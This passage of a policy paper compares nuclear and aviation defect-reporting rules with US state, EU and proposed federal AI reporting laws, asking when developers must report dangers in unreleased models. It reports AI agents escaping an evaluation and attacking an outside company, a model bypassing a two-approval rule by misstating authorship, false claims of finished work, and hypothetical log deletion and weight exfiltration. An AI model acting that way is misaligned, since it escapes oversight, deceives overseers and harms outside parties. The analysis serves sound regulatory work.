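In the eCFR text of Part 21, the main definition of a defect covers a deviation in a basic component "delivered to a purchaser". If the seal maker's technician had found the leak before any seals from the affected batch were delivered, the company could have scrapped the batch without notifying the NRC. But for part of a plant, such as pipework that a contractor is building on site, a dangerous deviation becomes a defect once the contractor has offered the pipework "to the purchaser for acceptance", even if the purchaser has not yet accepted it.

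The FAA's reporting duty begins when a defective product leaves the manufacturer's quality system, so the manufacturer of the cracked "B" nut had nothing to report while every flawed nut was still at the factory. The FAA lets each manufacturer decide where its system ends and advises it only to define the limits clearly. A manufacturer could presumably count a finished aircraft as inside its system during the last test flights and until the customer collects it.

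This exemption is for latent defects. If a faulty system causes a fire on one of those test flights, the event reporting duty in 21.3 may still apply, because its wording does not depend on whether the aircraft has left the quality system. But 21.3 binds only companies that hold an FAA approval. A company flying the prototype of an entirely new airliner does not yet have a type certificate for it and may not get one for years. The FAA's proposed rule *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) notes that applicants have five years from applying to obtain approval.

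There are good reasons to start reporting duties at delivery. Factories have inspectors to catch faulty parts, and they find some every day. If manufacturers had to report each one, the FAA would face the problem critics pointed out in 1970, that even a failed rivet would need a report. Customers also don't need a warning about a part that none of them has received.

### Companies seeking approval for a reactor design

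Part 21 duties start earlier for reactor designs. A company can ask the NRC to certify a standard design before anyone has ordered a plant, and the rule binds the company, its directors and its responsible officers from the time the company applies for certification. There may be no hardware at this stage, so Part 21 treats the design information as the basic component, whether or not the NRC has approved it yet.

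A design error can be a defect before anyone builds the reactor if it could create a substantial safety hazard. For example, an engineer might discover that the calculations for a backup cooling system assumed a pump twice as powerful as the one in the drawings.

A company might still argue that a mistake in a pending application doesn't count, because the relevant part of the definition refers to an error in "a design certification, or standard design approval", and a design under review has neither. But Part 21 makes applicants liable to civil penalties while their applications are pending, which would make little sense if they had nothing to report.

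Design errors are a better comparison for AI than faulty seals, because every plant built to a design shares its errors, just as every copy of a model has the same weights. But a reactor company has chosen to seek approval and has given the NRC a design to review. AI developers in the United States do not need approval before training a model, so a regulator would have no comparable submission to start from.

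### Breakdowns in quality assurance

According to the eCFR, Section 53.605 of the new reactor licensing rules, Part 53, requires companies to report defects they find in construction or manufacture, or in a final design released for either. It applies to companies with a permit to build a plant or a licence to manufacture reactors. Companies with a combined licence to build and operate a plant are also covered until the NRC makes the formal finding that comes before operation.

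They must also report any significant breakdown in their quality assurance programme that could have produced a defect in a basic component, "whether or not the breakdown actually resulted in a defect". Section 50.55(e) requires the same of companies building plants under the older licensing rules.

If an inspector at a reactor factory signs off 200 welds without looking at them, the company may have to report the inspector's conduct even if it later checks every weld and finds them all sound. This is because a bad weld could have gone into a reactor unnoticed. The main time limits are the same as in Part 21, but the company must keep its evaluations for at least ten years instead of five.

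The section can apply to a complete reactor that has never left the factory, so the NRC can require a manufacturer to report defects before a product ships. It requires more of a company making a whole reactor than of one making a seal.

An AI developer might have a similar breakdown if its monitoring software failed to record a model's actions for three weeks, or if staff accidentally ran the safety tests on an older snapshot of the model. Under a rule like 53.605, the developer would report the lapse even if new tests showed that the model was harmless. The regulator would only need to compare what the company did with what its procedures required, without first defining what makes a model dangerous.

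A duty to report lapses in procedure is useful only if the procedures are good. Nuclear builders must follow the NRC's quality assurance requirements, whereas AI developers largely write their own safety policies. A developer that promised few tests would have few lapses to report, so a law would also have to set minimum procedures.

### The 2020 law on airliners

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, after investigators found that during the approval of the 737 MAX, Boeing had not adequately told the FAA how much it had increased the power of MCAS. One section, now 49 U.S.C. 44704(e), covers companies that hold or are applying for a type certificate for a large airliner. It also covers amendments to existing certificates, but not supplemental type certificates.

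The U.S. Code directs the FAA to require five kinds of safety-critical information from these companies:

- how any system that can control the aircraft without a command from the pilots works, and how it can fail
- the same details for the autopilot and autothrottle, including how they show pilots which mode they are in
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results
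- any poor handling quality that meets the regulations only because software corrects it
- safety assessments of the automatic systems above, and of anything else whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

Applicants must also disclose new information, or a change to the design or analysis, that would materially alter what they have already submitted. For example, FAA standards require that a failure that could destroy an airliner be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. Suppose a company calculates that such a failure will occur once in ten billion hours. An engineer then finds a mistake, and the correct figure is once in ten million hours, 100 times the permitted rate. The company would have to tell the FAA, even though the aircraft has not yet carried passengers. In its proposed rule, the FAA gives a similar example of an analysis that misstated how likely a hazard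 was.

A company that knowingly violates these requirements faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, after written notice and an opportunity for a hearing. In setting the amount, the FAA must consider how long the company knew the information without disclosing it. If someone acting for the company knowingly makes a false statement about any of the five subjects, the FAA may fine that person and must revoke their airline transport pilot certificate if they have one.

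Almost six years later, the FAA has not finished putting the law into effect. In January 2024 it proposed that applicants submit the information within a year of applying or six months before they want their certificate, whichever comes first. After that, they would have three business days to report a discovery that changed this information. They would have to report directly to the FAA, not to company staff authorised to act for the agency.

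The proposal would also treat a company that already holds a certificate as knowing anything known to any current manager or any employee involved in certification. The company could not plead ignorance on the grounds that nobody had told its directors.

The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a notice dated 24 March 2026, extended the agency's interim policy for the second time and confirmed that the agency was still working on the rule. The FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, a list updated on 15 September, did not include a final rule. The interim notice does not have the force of law, so the penalties may be hard to use. The statute instructs the FAA to require disclosure, and a company could argue that it cannot violate a requirement the agency has not yet imposed. The FAA answers that applicants already submit this information under older certification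 rules, even if they do not label it "safety critical".

The notice also suggests when a discovery is firm enough to disclose. Companies need not tell the FAA about speculative design changes, but they should report a change that is "more likely than not" to go into the aircraft, and they should tell the agency when something they submitted earlier is no longer valid or sufficient. OpenAI's announcement about Astra in August 2026 shows why both parts of this test matter. OpenAI said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, which is a weaker claim than saying Astra more likely than not had them. But if OpenAI had previously given a regulator an assessment that ruled them out, that assessment would no longer have been valid, and the company would have had to correct it.

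The law works because applicants have already submitted information, which they can then be required to correct. Kwon and Casper point out that drug companies are in a similar position because they must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols and results before and during testing. An AI law could require developers to submit a risk assessment before a large training run and then keep it up to date.

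### What would count as delivery of an AI model?

The table matches each trigger with the closest stage in a model's progress from training to release.

| Existing reporting trigger | Closest stage for an AI model |
|---|---|
| A company applies for approval of a design | None at present, though a law could use the start of a large training run |
| A builder has a serious breakdown in quality assurance | A failure of testing or monitoring at any time from training onwards |
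| An aircraft product leaves the quality system | Staff start using the model for ordinary work |
| A builder offers part of a plant for acceptance | Outside testers receive access |
| A supplier delivers a component | The first partner or customer receives access |

Public launch is too late a starting point for these duties, although its date would be the easiest to establish. Under Part 21, delivery to one purchaser is enough to trigger them, even if the component is not on general sale. On this reading, Anthropic delivered Mythos Preview as soon as its first partner could use it.

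Giving outside testers access to a model resembles offering part of a nuclear plant to a buyer for acceptance, because in both cases people outside the company can examine the product. But unlike a buyer, who can refuse a badly built pipe, an outside tester usually cannot stop a release. If the reporting duty began when testers got access, a developer could also delay it by not inviting any.

If the duty started with internal use, it would have applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before Anthropic announced the model. But an earlier start achieves little if the deadline is long. Part 21 allows up to 60 days for evaluation, or less if the company can practicably finish sooner. Under the same rule, if Anthropic had documented a dangerous capability on 24 February, it could have had until 25 April to evaluate it, 18 days after the announcement.

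### Is internal use more like the factory or the field?

The main argument for treating an internal model like a part still in the factory is that the company knows who its users are and can withdraw the model from all of them at once, whereas airlines had to find and replace Boeing's bearings one aircraft at a time. Developers also keep changing a model while they test it. If one snapshot shows a dangerous tendency and further training removes it within days, a report would describe a model that nobody uses any more. If developers had to report every worrying result, the regulator might receive many reports about problems that developers were already correcting.

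However, unlike a part still in the factory, an AI model can do work before it is released. Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as use of a system that is "functioning, performing tasks, and generating value" within the company that made it, and they distinguish this from development. An internal model may also direct other AI systems, and an employee who can change its instructions might make it cause harm, deliberately or by mistake.

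A fault in an internal model can also affect later products. Kwon and Casper quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude, the company's AI model, is "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude". Similarly, a factory may sell thousands of bad parts because a gauge it uses to measure them is wrong, even though the gauge itself is never sold.

An AI model can also harm outsiders before it reaches a customer, unlike a leaking seal, which stays in the warehouse until someone ships it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

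Nuclear law offers another argument for applying these duties before release, because Part 21 binds plant operators as well as suppliers. An operator may never sell its plant, but the plant still puts its neighbours at risk. The part of the definition of a defect that protects a plant's operating safety limits therefore applies even if nothing has been delivered. An AI developer that uses its own model is both manufacturer and operator. It would be odd to give it the manufacturer's exemption for undelivered goods and ignore the operator's duty.

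A model is therefore more like a product in service once staff use it for real work or it can reach systems outside its test environment. It is more like a product still in the factory while staff run it only in isolation and the isolation holds. Because isolation can fail during a test, developers should have a duty to report actual escapes at every stage, like the event reporting duty in 21.3, which does not depend on the quality system.

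It may still be hard to say when internal use begins. Kwon and Casper note that internal systems can change continuously, because no customers are asking for stable versions. A developer could also describe months of daily use as testing. But Anthropic held its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before allowing wide internal use, so a company can set a definite date. A law could require every developer to record that date, just as the FAA advises manufacturers to define the limits of their quality systems.

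### A model that is never released

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026, but shelved the release in September because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). If a reporting duty began with delivery to a customer, OpenAI would not have to report those test results unless it later released the model.

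An aircraft manufacturer might regard this as a success, since the company's tests found the fault and the product was not released. A duty to report breakdowns in quality assurance would probably not apply either, because the tests appear to have worked.

But a developer that shelves a model, unlike a manufacturer that scraps a batch of seals, can keep the file, let staff go on using it or train another model from it. Other developers may be training models with the same tendency, and a warning would help them even if GPT-6.1 Astra never ran again.

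A duty like the one in the 2020 aircraft law would cover the case only if OpenAI had already told a regulator that it expected the model to stay within its authorised scope. The test results would have contradicted that assessment, and under the FAA's proposed time limit OpenAI would have had three business days to correct it. A duty that started with internal use would not require an earlier submission, but it would apply only if staff had used the model in their work before OpenAI shelved it.

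## What must AI developers already report about unreleased models?

An AI developer that discovers a dangerous capability in an unreleased model generally does not have to report it promptly to anyone. As of December 2026, California requires prompt reports only of certain incidents, most of which involve actual harm. Large developers there must also send the state periodic summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union requires a notice, sometimes before release, when a developer trains a model above a certain size, but the notice concerns the amount of computing, not what the model can do.

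For a little over a year, a US executive order required developers to report the results of safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A bill introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would create a duty much closer to those of nuclear and aircraft manufacturers.

### Whom the state laws bind

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first of the three state laws. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315, share most of SB 53's definitions, often word for word.

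All three laws apply to frontier developers, companies that have trained or started training a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The laws can therefore apply to a company before it has released anything. But they define a "frontier model" as one that "was trained" with that much computing, so a lawyer could argue that an incident halfway through the training run does not yet involve a frontier model.

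All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face penalties for failing to do so. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. An investor-funded start-up with a frontier model but little revenue would have to report an incident to California, but the state could not fine it under SB 53 for failing to report. Part 21 has a similar gap for nuclear suppliers that miss a deadline through carelessness.

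### Four kinds of incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident identically, as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised copying or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

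A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share value does not count as property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

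Suppose a developer tests its new model on an isolated copy of a power grid's control system and finds that the model can break in without human help. None of the three laws requires an incident report, because the dangerous capability has not caused an incident. If a thief then copies the model's weights, the developer still does not have to file an incident report until someone is injured or the theft leads to a catastrophe, which may be months after the theft.

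The deception category is the only one that does not require harm. If the same model, while doing ordinary coding work for the company, deleted the logs that showed it probing a real power grid, the developer would probably have to report it, but would not have to if the deletion happened in a test designed to see whether the model would delete logs.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that the deception category is too hard to apply. A developer may need the investigation that a report is supposed to prompt to tell whether a model deceived its staff, or whether the behaviour shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the category clearly covered even the Hugging Face breach of July 2026.

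The definition is also narrower than the legislatures' stated purpose. California and New York both said that incident reports would help the government monitor "advanced capabilities" that might threaten the public, but neither made the discovery of such a capability reportable. New York's original law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, came closer. According to Cozen O'Connor's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), it used a wider term, "safety incident", that included events suggesting a model could cause critical harm. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed an amendment on 27 March 2026 that brought some key definitions into line with California's.

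### State deadlines and penalties

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it has occurred, or after learning enough to believe so reasonably | 72 hours after learning enough to believe reasonably that it has occurred |
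| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same as in New York |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury from an incident must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

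New York and Illinois have avoided the weakness of 21.3, under which the reporting period starts when the manufacturer makes its own determination. In these states, the period starts once the developer has enough facts to justify believing that an incident has occurred, even if no one has formally decided that it has. If staff have those facts at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. California would allow until 16 March if the developer discovered the incident on the same day.

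The reports can be very short. A developer must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The reporting forms must also ask whether the incident involved internal use. Unlike a nuclear supplier, the developer does not have to describe its corrective action or say who is responsible for it.

A late change to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. That is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. In each state, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty for failing to report an incident.

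### Summaries of the risks from internal use

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. California lets the developer set the schedule, while New York's office has to agree to any alternative. This requirement is the only part of the state laws likely to alert officials to a dangerous capability before release and before it has caused harm.

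But the summaries are a weak substitute for defect reports. Suppose a developer sends them on the last day of each calendar quarter, and on 5 April 2027 it completes an assessment finding that its internal coding model could carry out a catastrophic cyberattack if it escaped control. The state might not learn of this until 30 June, 86 days later, compared with 69 days in the pump seal example.

The summaries may also leave out some dangerous capabilities, because they cover only the risk from internal use. For example, a model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon would be very dangerous if the public could use it. But if only a few trusted employees could use it, the developer might reasonably judge the risk from internal use to be low and write little about the capability in its summary.

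The laws require a summary of "any assessment" but don't specify which tests a developer must run or how often. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess dangerous capabilities and manage the risks of internal use, but they write it themselves. (Illinois does not require a framework until 2028.) A developer that skips a test can face a penalty if its framework promised that test, but the risk is much lower if it didn't.

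Officials must keep the summaries confidential. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal models, according to the California Legislature's analysis. New York's office may pass the summaries to other government bodies. California and Illinois expressly allow their agencies to share incident reports with the federal government, but those provisions do not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because the federal government is better able than a state emergency agency to judge a threat to national security.

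By the time it deploys a model, a large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, and all three laws exclude access given mainly for evaluation or development. Outside testers can therefore examine a model for months before the developer has to publish the summary, and if the developer never deploys the model, it never has to publish one.

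### Checks on what developers report

Under Part 21, the NRC can inspect a company's records and premises, but none of the three laws gives officials that right over AI developers. Illinois goes furthest towards independent checks. From 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the rules on safety frameworks, public risk reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor must have access to all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, and the auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other. The audit does not have to cover the rules on reporting incidents, which are in a separate section.

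The laws also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This prevents a developer from publicly denying a danger it knows about, though it could still say nothing.

Employees may be able to report dangers that the company does not have to report. In California and Illinois, staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents are protected from punishment by the developer if they tell certain authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if it has not caused an incident. An engineer who believed the power grid model posed such a danger could go to the state Attorney General, even though her employer had no duty to report it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports it receives with officers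 and directors at least quarterly, unless an employee has accused one of them.

This resembles the notices that nuclear suppliers must post, but it relies on a worried employee deciding to speak up. Late changes to California's law also removed contractors from the protection. New York's act has no such section.

New York could also fill the gap through regulation. Its new office can write regulations, and the act allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might use this power to require reports of dangerous capabilities, although a developer could object that the legislature deliberately chose a narrower definition.

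### The European Union

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting this threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will. According to Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, developers can know before training is complete that a model will meet the threshold, because they allocate computing in advance.

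A developer that commits enough computing in June to a training run ending in October might therefore have to notify the Commission by early July. At that point nobody would know whether the model could hack a power grid. The developer must show in the notice that the model meets the threshold, so the Commission would learn early that a large new model is coming, but not what dangers it might pose. The developer can also argue in the notice that the model does not pose a systemic risk despite its size.

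It is less clear whether the duty covers a model that a company never intends to release. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines a provider as one who develops a model and places it on the market. Springlex's *Article 52 Procedure* shows that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A recital suggests that a company's purely internal use of a model can also fall outside the Act if that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A developer could cite these passages to argue that it owes no notice for a model it keeps to itself. The early notice makes most sense for a model that its developer plans to sell.

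Providers of systemic-risk models must also report serious incidents, which the Act defines by the harm they cause. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers can meet this and other duties. The Code is voluntary, and providers may show that they comply with the Act in other ways.

When a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, a company that has signed the Code must report it within two days of becoming aware of it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that a reasonable suspicion of the model's involvement is enough. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and ten days for a death. It is 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for violations of fundamental rights.

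According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Its reports have to cover the chain of events, the model's involvement, the root cause and any corrective action. This is much more than the American states require. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, as MLex (2025) reported. (Separate rules, which Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) describes, govern incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems.)

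The developer would not have to report the power grid model as a serious incident while it remained in its test environment. However, the EU requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, which the American states leave to each developer's framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that companies following the Code must complete a risk management process before major deployment decisions, such as a release in the EU. They must also give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks at about the time of release. A developer that discovered a dangerous capability six months before release could generally wait until that report to describe it.

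The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing very large models, or showing an intention to do so. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the federal government collect information from industries important to national defence. Until the department set its own threshold, the order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that California later adopted. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations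 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. The order named subjects including biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and a model's ability to copy itself. The duty applied during development, so a company could not avoid it by delaying or cancelling a release.

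This was simpler than defect reporting in one respect, because the company did not have to judge whether a result was dangerous enough to report. It had to send in its results whether they were alarming or reassuring, and officials could judge the danger themselves. If the developer of the power grid model had tested the model's hacking ability, it would have had to report the result.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalized the rule. Critics had argued that Congress did not intend the Defense Production Act for routine oversight of AI, but no court settled the question before the order ended. Because the duty to report before release came from an executive order, President Trump could end it by revoking the order, which he did on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

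### Voluntary testing agreements

The Commerce Department can still learn about some unreleased models through agreements with their developers. In August 2024 its AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that provided for access to major new models before and after release. The department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

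Unlike written reports, direct access lets government testers look for dangers that the developer missed or misjudged, as Boeing misjudged the MD-11's bearings. But the agreements are voluntary. A developer that found a dangerous capability before the testers arrived would not break any reporting law by keeping it secret, and a developer that decided not to release a model might never offer it for testing.

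### Representative Moran's bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, would require reports to the Secretary of Commerce. Despite its title, it covers far more than incidents. Developers would have to report:

- behaviour expressing that a model is trying to escape human control, for example by deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown
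- theft of a model's weights, a credible attempt at theft, or signs that the model itself is trying to move its weights outside a testing environment
- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important software or infrastructure
- an ability to speed up or automate AI research substantially without being prompted, if the developer knows or reasonably believes that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety
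- capabilities that could help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that would otherwise be beyond them
- near misses that were prevented only by luck or by somebody other than the developer
- anything else that the Secretary adds by regulation.

The cyber and weapons items apply only to capabilities that could pose serious risks to national security or public safety, but they apply even if the model is unreleased and has caused no harm. The developer of the power grid model would have to report the model's ability within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it existed. If a thief copied the weights, the developer would have to report that too, even if nobody was hurt.

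The near-miss provision would cover a model that tried to send its weights to an outside computer and failed only because that computer happened to be off. If the developer's security had blocked the transfer, the incident would not be a near miss, though the attempt might be reportable under the provision on weights.

Under the bill, developers would not have to report a model's attempts to evade control if the attempts occurred only in a test designed to provoke them, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour did not indicate how the model would act in production. The bill has no similar exception for dangerous capabilities, which is sensible because developers usually discover a capability by testing for it.

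The bill's seven-day deadline is much shorter than the 60 days Part 21 allows for evaluation, and the bill requires even faster reports of imminent or continuing dangers. Developers could report what they knew and add to it later. However, the bill does not require them to test their models, so a developer that never checked whether its model could help make weapons might not know enough to have to report.

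The bill also leaves its coverage to the Secretary, who would have 180 days after enactment to set thresholds for models and developers, based on capability or other measures. If a threshold were based only on capability, a developer might have to discover that its model was dangerous before it knew that the law applied. The states' test avoids this problem because it is based on the amount of computing.

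The bill would give Commerce powers that the state agencies lack. The department could inspect records, issue subpoenas and order a developer to correct its failures. It could impose a penalty of up to $2 million for each violation and count each day of a continuing violation separately. A developer that reported 30 days late could therefore face up to $60 million in penalties, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation under the state laws.

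In return, no court could admit a report as evidence against the company that sent it, and no government could use the information to regulate that company or take enforcement action against it. Officials could still use a report to prevent a danger or to enforce the reporting duty itself. It may be hard to distinguish preventing a danger from regulating the company, for instance if Commerce wanted a developer to stop using the power grid model.

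The bill could eventually replace some state incident reports, because each state law lets officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule. Illinois could not accept the bill as drafted, because its law allows this only if the federal rule requires independent audits. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

### The AI rules beside Part 21 and 21.3

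The table leaves out the 2023 order, which is no longer in force, and the testing agreements, which impose no general reporting duty. The Part 21 column describes the procedure for component suppliers.

| | Part 21 | 21.3 | State AI laws | EU AI Act and Code | Moran bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting trigger | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | A fault that has caused a listed occurrence, or could cause one after the product leaves the quality system | Three kinds of actual harm, or deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Amount of computing used in training; serious incidents | Dangerous capabilities, attempts to evade control, theft of weights and near misses |
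| Clock | 60 days to evaluate, 5 working days to tell a director or officer, 2 days to notify the NRC | 24 hours after the manufacturer's determination | 15 days after discovery in California; 72 hours after reasonable belief in New York and Illinois | Two weeks for the notice; 2 to 15 days for incidents | 7 days after knowledge or reasonable belief |
| Duty to evaluate | Yes, for each deviation | None stated | Only as the developer's own framework provides | Yes, for systemic-risk models | None |
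| Personal responsibility | Directors and responsible officers | None | None | None | None |
| Inspection | The NRC can inspect records and premises | None in 21.3 itself | None by officials; private audits in Illinois from 2028 | The Commission can demand information and access to models | Commerce could inspect records and issue subpoenas |
| Penalty | Fines for directors and officers who knowingly fail to notify | None stated in 21.3 | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois; large developers only | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $2 million a day |
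| Must a company report a danger that has caused no harm? | Yes, after delivery | Yes, after the product leaves the quality system | Not as an incident, unless the model deceived its developer; a quarterly summary may mention it | Not as an incident; the risk report at release may describe it | Yes, before or after release |

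## What would count as a reportable defect in an AI model?

An AI model could be defective because it has a dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-protected computers, or because it behaves dangerously, for example by breaking into computers that nobody asked it to attack. No purchase contract or approved design sets out what a frontier model should be able to do, so a reporting law would need a different baseline from the nuclear rule's.

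A reportable defect in an AI model could be defined by the developer's own safety policy, by a fixed list of occurrences like the one in the aircraft rule (14 CFR 21.3), or by a general test of danger like the "substantial safety hazard" in the nuclear rule (10 CFR Part 21). Each misses important cases that another would catch, so a workable definition would probably have to combine them.

### Capability and malfunction

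A pump seal that leaks after 12 days has failed to do its job, but GPT-6 Astra's skill at hacking is not a failure, because defenders can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. If OpenAI had bought Astra from a supplier, this skill would not have been grounds for returning the model.

Part 21 can treat a nuclear component as defective even if it meets its contract. But these components are dangerous when they are too weak, too slow or wrongly made, so no one reports them for performing too well.

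AI models also malfunction in more familiar ways. Anthropic studied 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5, a model it announced in June 2026, and found nine cases in which the model had worked around a block instead of stopping. In one, the company's procedure required two approvals for code written by an AI agent but only one for code written by a person. The model tried to record the user as the author so that one approval would be enough, but a permission check stopped it. An engineer could recognise this as a deviation by reading the procedure.

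Developers look for the two problems with different tests. To measure a capability, testers ask the model to do something dangerous. To find a malfunction, they give it a legitimate task and see whether it stays within its instructions. Good results on one kind of test are weak evidence of good results on the other. OpenAI accepted this when it said that Astra could cause serious harm either because a malicious person misused it or because the model took unauthorised actions when no user meant any harm.

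### The developer's own policy

Many developers have published safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to take stronger precautions. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the 12 policies it compared. Under OpenAI's policy, for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

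A threshold like this is the closest AI equivalent of a purchase contract. The company wrote it before it had the result, designed tests around it and told its staff what would happen if a model reached it. A law could require a report whenever a model reaches such a threshold.

The obvious weakness of using a company's own policy as the standard is that the company can change it. All 12 policies provide for updates, and three set no capability thresholds. Revisions don't always weaken a policy. Anthropic has rewritten one of its thresholds for autonomous AI in a way that it believes would include several of its past models. But a developer facing an unfavorable test result would have a reason to weaken its policy. A supplier can't change a purchase contract on its own after making the part. A law could provide similar protection by holding each model to the policy in force when its training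 began.

Developers also publish rules for behaviour, such as the constitution in which Anthropic describes the values it wants its Claude models to have. If every departure from such rules were reportable, the regulator would receive a great many trivial reports. In Anthropic's sample of 886 uses, Mythos 5 stated an unchecked guess as fact in 41 cases, and in 16 it claimed to have finished or checked work when it had not. A law could copy Part 21 and require developers to evaluate each departure but report only the dangerous ones.

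### A list of occurrences

A list modelled on 21.3 might include breaking into an outside computer system, escaping from a test environment and deceiving the people who oversee the model. Its advantage is that the developer would not have to decide how serious an occurrence was. As with an engine failure under 21.3, the developer would have to report a break-in even if the agent did no harm and took nothing.

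The list would still need careful wording. In a 2026 evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, AI agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Their instructions named the simulated networks they could attack and several systems they could not. But OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, pointed out that nobody had told the agents how they could use their internet connection. Section 21.3 excuses manufacturers from reporting failures caused by improper use, and a developer might argue that giving an agent incomplete instructions is a form of improper use.

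The law could avoid this argument by using a test of whether the owner of the outside system had consented, rather than whether the model had disobeyed. "Deception", which Arnold and Llerena consider hard to define, needs similar treatment. A list of reportable defects could name observable acts, such as deleting a log or misstating who wrote a piece of code, rather than refer to what an AI agent intended.

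Even a legislature's most careful list would leave out new kinds of failure, just as 21.3 leaves out evacuation slides. AISI has acknowledged a similar limit in its own tests, which draw on earlier incidents and may miss failures that no previous model has shown.

Lists of occurrences are also poor at catching dangerous knowledge. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon might answer test questions for months without doing anything on the list. The law could, as 21.3 does, also require developers to report anything that "could" lead to a listed occurrence, such as a biological attack. But developers would then have to judge what could happen, and the main advantage of a list is that it spares them that judgment.

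### A general hazard test

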